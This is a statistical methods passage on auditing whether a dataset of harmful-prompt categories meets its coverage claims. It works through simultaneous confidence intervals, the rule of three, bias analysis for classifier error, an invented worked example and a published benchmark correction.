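Once auditors have settled on a labelling rule, a coverage claim becomes a statement about true counts, and the hand labels can support it, refute it or leave it undecided. Auditors can legitimately report that a claim is undecided. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, compared language models under two prompt settings and named a better model only when the evidence favoured the same one in both. On one science test, Qwen2-1.5B trailed Llama-3.2-3B by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt had no solved examples and led by 16.6 points when it had two. Averaging the two results would have put Qwen ahead and hidden the reversal. Similarly, if one counting rule gives 150 weapons prompts and another gives 250, the auditor should test the claim under each rule instead of averaging the counts.

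### A test for each kind of claim

| Claim | Supported if | Refuted if |
|---|---|---|
| The category is present | Reviewers confirm one item | Reviewers read every item and find none |
| Every category has at least n items | Every lower bound is at least n | Any upper bound is below n |
| The largest category is at most r times the smallest | The highest upper bound is at most r times the lowest lower bound | One category's lower bound is more than r times another's upper bound |
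| The shares match an outside population | Every share is within a stated tolerance, and the builder sampled that population at random | A share is clearly outside the tolerance |

An auditor can test a presence claim without a random sample. In the invented dataset of 10,000 prompts, the auditor would have to read about six prompts labelled weapons, on average, to find one that is really about weapons.

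To support a claim that a category has at least 200 items, an audit needs a 95% lower bound of at least 200, not just an estimate above 200. Suppose the category truly has 190 items and the audit's standard error is 20. Nearly one audit in four would give an estimate of 205 or more, so an auditor who only compared the estimate with 200 would often accept the false claim. Requiring the lower bound to reach 200 keeps that risk to about 5%.

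The risk of accepting a false claim stays the same however many categories there are. If the claim is false, at least one category is too small, and the auditor would have to overestimate that particular category to accept the claim. But one low result is enough to refute the claim, and with 50 categories, any of them could produce a low result by chance.

To support a claim of balance, the auditor has to show that any imbalance is small. Failing to find imbalance is not enough, since a small audit would rarely detect it. Hemerik (2026) explains in *Multiple Testing* that when a test fails to reject a hypothesis, the analyst makes no claim. Suppose an auditor reads 100 random prompts from a dataset with four categories and finds exactly 25 of each. With bounds that hold for all four categories together, the largest category could still be 2.3 times the size of the smallest. The same even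 split from 1,000 prompts would lower that limit to 1.3.

A claim about an outside population also depends on how the builder collected the data. Lin and colleagues designed ATLAS to measure the submitted dataset, not a wider population. Even if reviewers read 10,000 randomly collected requests and found 100 about weapons, the share in the population could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 1.2%. If the builder kept only English requests, or chose items to reproduce published category shares, matching shares would be weak evidence about the population. The auditor needs to know the source, the dates, the sampling method and every filter.

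### Testing 15 or 50 categories together

If an auditor calculates 15 independent 95% intervals, there is a 54% chance that at least one misses its true value. With 50 intervals, the chance is 92%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error rate by the number of intervals. To be 95% confident in all 15 intervals together, the auditor calculates each one at 99.67% confidence. With 50 intervals, each needs 99.9%. This works because the chance that at least one interval misses its true value can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 15 × 0.05/15 = 5%. The intervals don't have to be independent, and here they aren't, because the category counts add up to a fixed total. *A New Framework of Multistage Estimation* (2008) applies the same inequality to category counts when items are drawn without replacement, as in a dataset audit.

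When the normal approximation is good, the corrected intervals are about 1.5 times as wide as ordinary ones for 15 categories and 1.7 times as wide for 50. Restoring the original width would take 2.2 times as many checks for 15 categories and 2.8 times as many for 50. *Prediction intervals for overdispersed multinomial data with application to historical controls* (2026) warns that the guarantee holds only if each separate interval is valid. An interval based on the normal approximation may not be valid for a rare category with two or three confirmed items.

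An auditor who only wants to list the categories below a minimum can use Holm's method. It ranks the categories by strength of evidence and tests the strongest at 0.05/15, the next at 0.05/14 and so on, stopping at the first result that is not significant. Hemerik shows that it detects every category that Bonferroni would, and sometimes more. Bonferroni is more convenient for a published table because it gives an interval for each category.

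### When the auditor never finds a category

If a category's share is s, the chance that n random checks include none of its items is about (1 − s)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on s of about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If 300 random checks of the invented dataset found no weapons prompts, the upper limit would be 1%, or 100 prompts, which is the true number.

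*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that allows other error levels by replacing the 3 with ln(1/α), where α is the allowed error. With a Bonferroni correction, this value is 5.7 for 15 categories and 6.9 for 50. With 50 categories and 300 checks, a category that never appeared could still make up 2.3% of the dataset, or 230 prompts.

Finding no items is therefore weak evidence that a rare category is absent. *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* looked for RNA features that occur in liver tumours but not in healthy tissue. Under one criterion, the number of candidates fell from 981 to 8 when the study required enough normal samples to support each apparent absence. A small set of samples was expected to contain no instances of a rare feature even if the feature occurred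 in healthy tissue.

The limit also holds only if reviewers recognise every item they are looking for. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thorough the detection methods were as well as how many patients took part. If reviewers recognise only 80% of weapons prompts, the limit from 300 checks rises from 1% to 1.25%.

Reading the whole dataset would settle whether it contains a category. If the auditor reads a random half, the chance of missing a category with five items is only 3%. If the auditor reads a random tenth and finds no items from a category, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the dataset contains fewer than 29 such items.

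### A full audit of the 1,600 prompts

Suppose a builder has selected 400 prompts with each model-assigned label from the invented dataset and claims that there are 400 in every category. The auditor draws 100 at random from each label group, and reviewers who can't see the labels categorise them. These results are invented too, and close to what the auditor would find on average:

| Label | Truly fraud | Truly hate | Truly self-harm | Truly weapons |
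|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 96 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hate | 8 | 89 | 3 | 0 |
| Self-harm | 21 | 18 | 61 | 0 |
| Weapons | 54 | 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Total found | 179 | 130 | 75 | 16 |
| Estimated count (× 4) | 716 | 520 | 300 | 64 |

The estimate for weapons is 64, but the auditor needs an upper bound to refute the claim of 400. The first part of that bound covers the prompts labelled weapons. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found that the textbook interval often fails for small samples and for proportions near 0 or 1, and that the Wilson interval does much better. If k of n checked items belong to the category, its limits are:

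[k + z²/2 ± z × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)] ÷ (n + z²)

With k = 16, n = 100 and z = 1.96, the upper limit is 24.4%, or 98 of the 400 prompts.

The second part of the bound covers weapons prompts with other labels. The reviewers found none, but on average the other 1,200 prompts contain about four, and an audit of this size would miss all four about a third of the time. The auditor checked a quarter of each group, so the 300 checks can be treated as one sample. Each part of the bound gets half of the 5% error, so the numerator is 3.7 instead of 3. The upper limit is 3.7/300 = 1.2%, or 15 of the 1,200 prompts.

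The two parts allow at most 98 + 15 = 113 weapons prompts in total, so the claim of 400 fails. Testing all four categories together raises the limit to 136. The next table gives intervals that all hold at once with about 95% confidence. For the other three categories, the intervals use the usual standard error for a sample drawn by label group.

| Category | Estimate | Interval | At least 200 | At least 300 | At least 400 |
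|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 716 | 653–779 | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Hate | 520 | 463–577 | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Self-harm | 300 | 248–352 | Supported | Undecided | Refuted |
| Weapons | 64 | 36–136 | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted |

The set contains about 301 self-harm prompts on average, so a claim of at least 300 would probably be true, but this audit can't confirm it. Even if the auditor read the other 300 prompts labelled self-harm, the estimate would still be uncertain by about 31 prompts in each direction, mostly because of self-harm prompts labelled weapons. When the true count is this close to the claimed minimum, the auditor may have to read nearly every prompt.

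A claim of at least 250 is also undecided, but only because the auditor tested four categories. An auditor who had chosen in advance to test only self-harm could use a one-sided 95% bound of about 265 and accept the claim. The auditor should therefore publish the list of planned tests before seeing the results.

The intervals also refute the claim of balance. There are at least 653 fraud prompts and at most 136 weapons prompts, so the largest category is at least 4.8 times the size of the smallest.

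These calculations assume that the auditor drew prompts individually. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) notes that repeated samples from one person are not independent, and the same is true of prompts written from one template. Anglin adjusts for this with the same formula that Kohli used for effective votes. If an auditor picked ten jailbreak templates at random and read 30 versions of each, a correlation of 0.1 within templates would give the 300 checks the precision of about 77 independent ones.

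### When error rates are known only within a range

An auditor who can't label any of the dataset by hand may have only a rough idea of the classifier's error rates, perhaps from tests on other data. Epidemiologists handle similar uncertainty with quantitative bias analysis, which recalculates a result under different assumptions about the errors. The assumed values usually come from validation studies, earlier research, expert judgement or theoretical limits, according to *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* (Gerlach-Wood, Tilling and colleagues, 2025).

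A simple bias analysis uses one value for each error rate. A multidimensional one tries many combinations. In the invented dataset of 10,000, where 4.45% of prompts have the weapons label, the adjusted count gives these numbers of weapons prompts:

| False positive rate | Sensitivity 60% | Sensitivity 70% | Sensitivity 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | 254 | 216 | 188 |
| 3.8% | 116 | 98 | 85 |
| 4.2% | 45 | 38 | 33 |
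| 4.6% | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

The auditor should report the range of 33 to 254, not just the middle estimate of 98. The range leaves out the chance variation in each estimate, so it is not a confidence interval. Most of the range's width comes from the false positive rate, so the auditor should measure that rate first. The impossible results in the bottom row are evidence against a rate as high as 4.6%.

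When there is little basis for choosing a range of error rates, the auditor can find the error rate at which the conclusion changes. At a sensitivity of 70%, for example, the dataset has at least 200 weapons prompts only if the false positive rate is 3.1% or lower, so a builder defending that claim would need to show that the rate is that low.

Probabilistic bias analysis gives each error rate a distribution and repeats the correction for thousands of random draws. Suppose the sensitivity is 70% and every false positive rate from 3.0% to 4.6% is equally likely. About 7% of the draws would put the count at 200 or more, and 9% would give an impossible negative count. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of software that detects strokes on head scans, used 50,000 draws to allow for mistakes in the radiologists' reference labels. It discarded impossible results and reported the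 proportion kept.

Researchers seldom do any of this. Gerlach-Wood and colleagues cite a review of 565 medical papers, of which 44% mentioned measurement error. Only 7% of those, about 17 papers, investigated or corrected it. They also found a lack of software for categorical variables, so an auditor with 15 harm categories may have to write a program that repeats the matrix correction for each plausible confusion matrix.

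### A published correction: AuAu

In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) corrected a published benchmark for classifier error. They measured how often 17 language models endorsed authoritarian views, using other language models to label the responses, and used the count adjusted for labelling errors. Estimating the share of a harm category is the same problem.

In one part of the benchmark, models gave written answers to statements from psychological questionnaires. Three judge models labelled each answer, and it counted as authoritarian only if all three agreed. Individually, the judges caught 47% to 61% of the authoritarian answers and wrongly flagged 7% to 12% of the others. Requiring agreement reduced the false positive rate to 3% but lowered the sensitivity to 38%. Einwiller and colleagues accepted the lower sensitivity because false positives do more damage when the category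 is rare.

They estimated these rates from 200 hand-labelled answers. Authoritarian answers were rare, so they took half of the 200 from those a preliminary judge had flagged, then reweighted the results to match the full set of answers.

For the intervals, they used a joint bootstrap, which has four steps:

1. Draw a new set of model answers, with replacement, from the originals.
2. Draw a new set of hand-labelled answers, with replacement, within each sampling group.
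3. Recalculate the flagged share, sensitivity and false positive rate, and correct the share.
4. Repeat many times and take the middle 95% of the corrected shares.

The intervals include uncertainty in the error rates, which resampling only the model answers would have treated as exact. They are wide. DeepSeek V3.2 had a corrected share of 16.7%, with an interval from 7.4% to 35.7%, and GigaChat had 79.0%, with an interval from 51.6% to 100%. Youden's J is only 0.35, so each percentage point added to the flagged share raises the corrected share by nearly three points.

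Another part used 1,000 realistic writing requests and a single judge trained for the task, with a sensitivity of 58% and a false positive rate that rounded to zero. The highest corrected rate was 7.7%, with a bootstrap interval from 4.8% to 14.1%. This interval probably understates the uncertainty. Einwiller and colleagues measured the final judge's errors on about a fifth of their 296 hand-labelled responses. Only about 16 of these would have come from the group that an earlier model had labelled non-authoritarian, which represents most real responses. Finding no false positives among 16 responses would be compatible with a false positive rate as high as 17%, but the bootstrap misses this possibility because resampling those 16 can never produce a false positive.

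The flagged shares put a much tighter limit on the false positive rate. One model had a corrected rate of 0.5%, which implies that the judge flagged only about 0.3% of its responses, so the judge's false positive rate on that model can't be much higher than 0.3%. The same limit applies to the other models only if the judge treats their responses the same way.

### What a dataset report should contain

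The entries below are for the 1,600 prompts:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | At least 400 prompts per category, one primary category per prompt |
| Classifier | Model name and version, date of use, full prompt and settings |
| Selection | 400 drawn at random per label from 10,000, and the label counts in that pool |
| Audit sample | 100 drawn at random per label, with reviewers unable to see the labels |
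| Confusion matrix | All 16 counts, plus the size of each label group |
| Raw shares | 25% for each category |
| Corrected shares | Fraud 45% (41–49%), hate 33% (29–36%), self-harm 19% (16–22%), weapons 4% (2–9%) |
| Items without a label | Number the model declined, what happened to them, and number the reviewers could not decide |

A coverage report should give more than the classifier's name. Feng and colleagues identify the exact build of their fault detector, the date they trained it and the version of the rule that graded its alarms. They also describe how they drew each group of recordings and give the weights, so a reader can recalculate the totals.

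The confusion matrix should contain counts, because rounding the rates can change a corrected share. *AuAu* gives a false positive rate of 0.03 for its three judges, which could be anything from 2.5% to 3.5%. If the judges flagged 5% of a model's answers, the corrected share would be 7.0% at the lower rate and 4.3% at the higher one. Counts also let readers calculate intervals when a report omits them. In an informal search, Anglin found that fewer than half of the articles that used language models and gave performance figures included any measure of uncertainty.

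The report should list unlabelled items separately for each group, since leaving them out can change the result. Feng and colleagues gave their reviewer 25 recordings from machines with planted faults. The reviewer flagged 19, passed two and could not decide on four. Sensitivity is 90% if the undecided recordings are left out and 76% if they count as misses.
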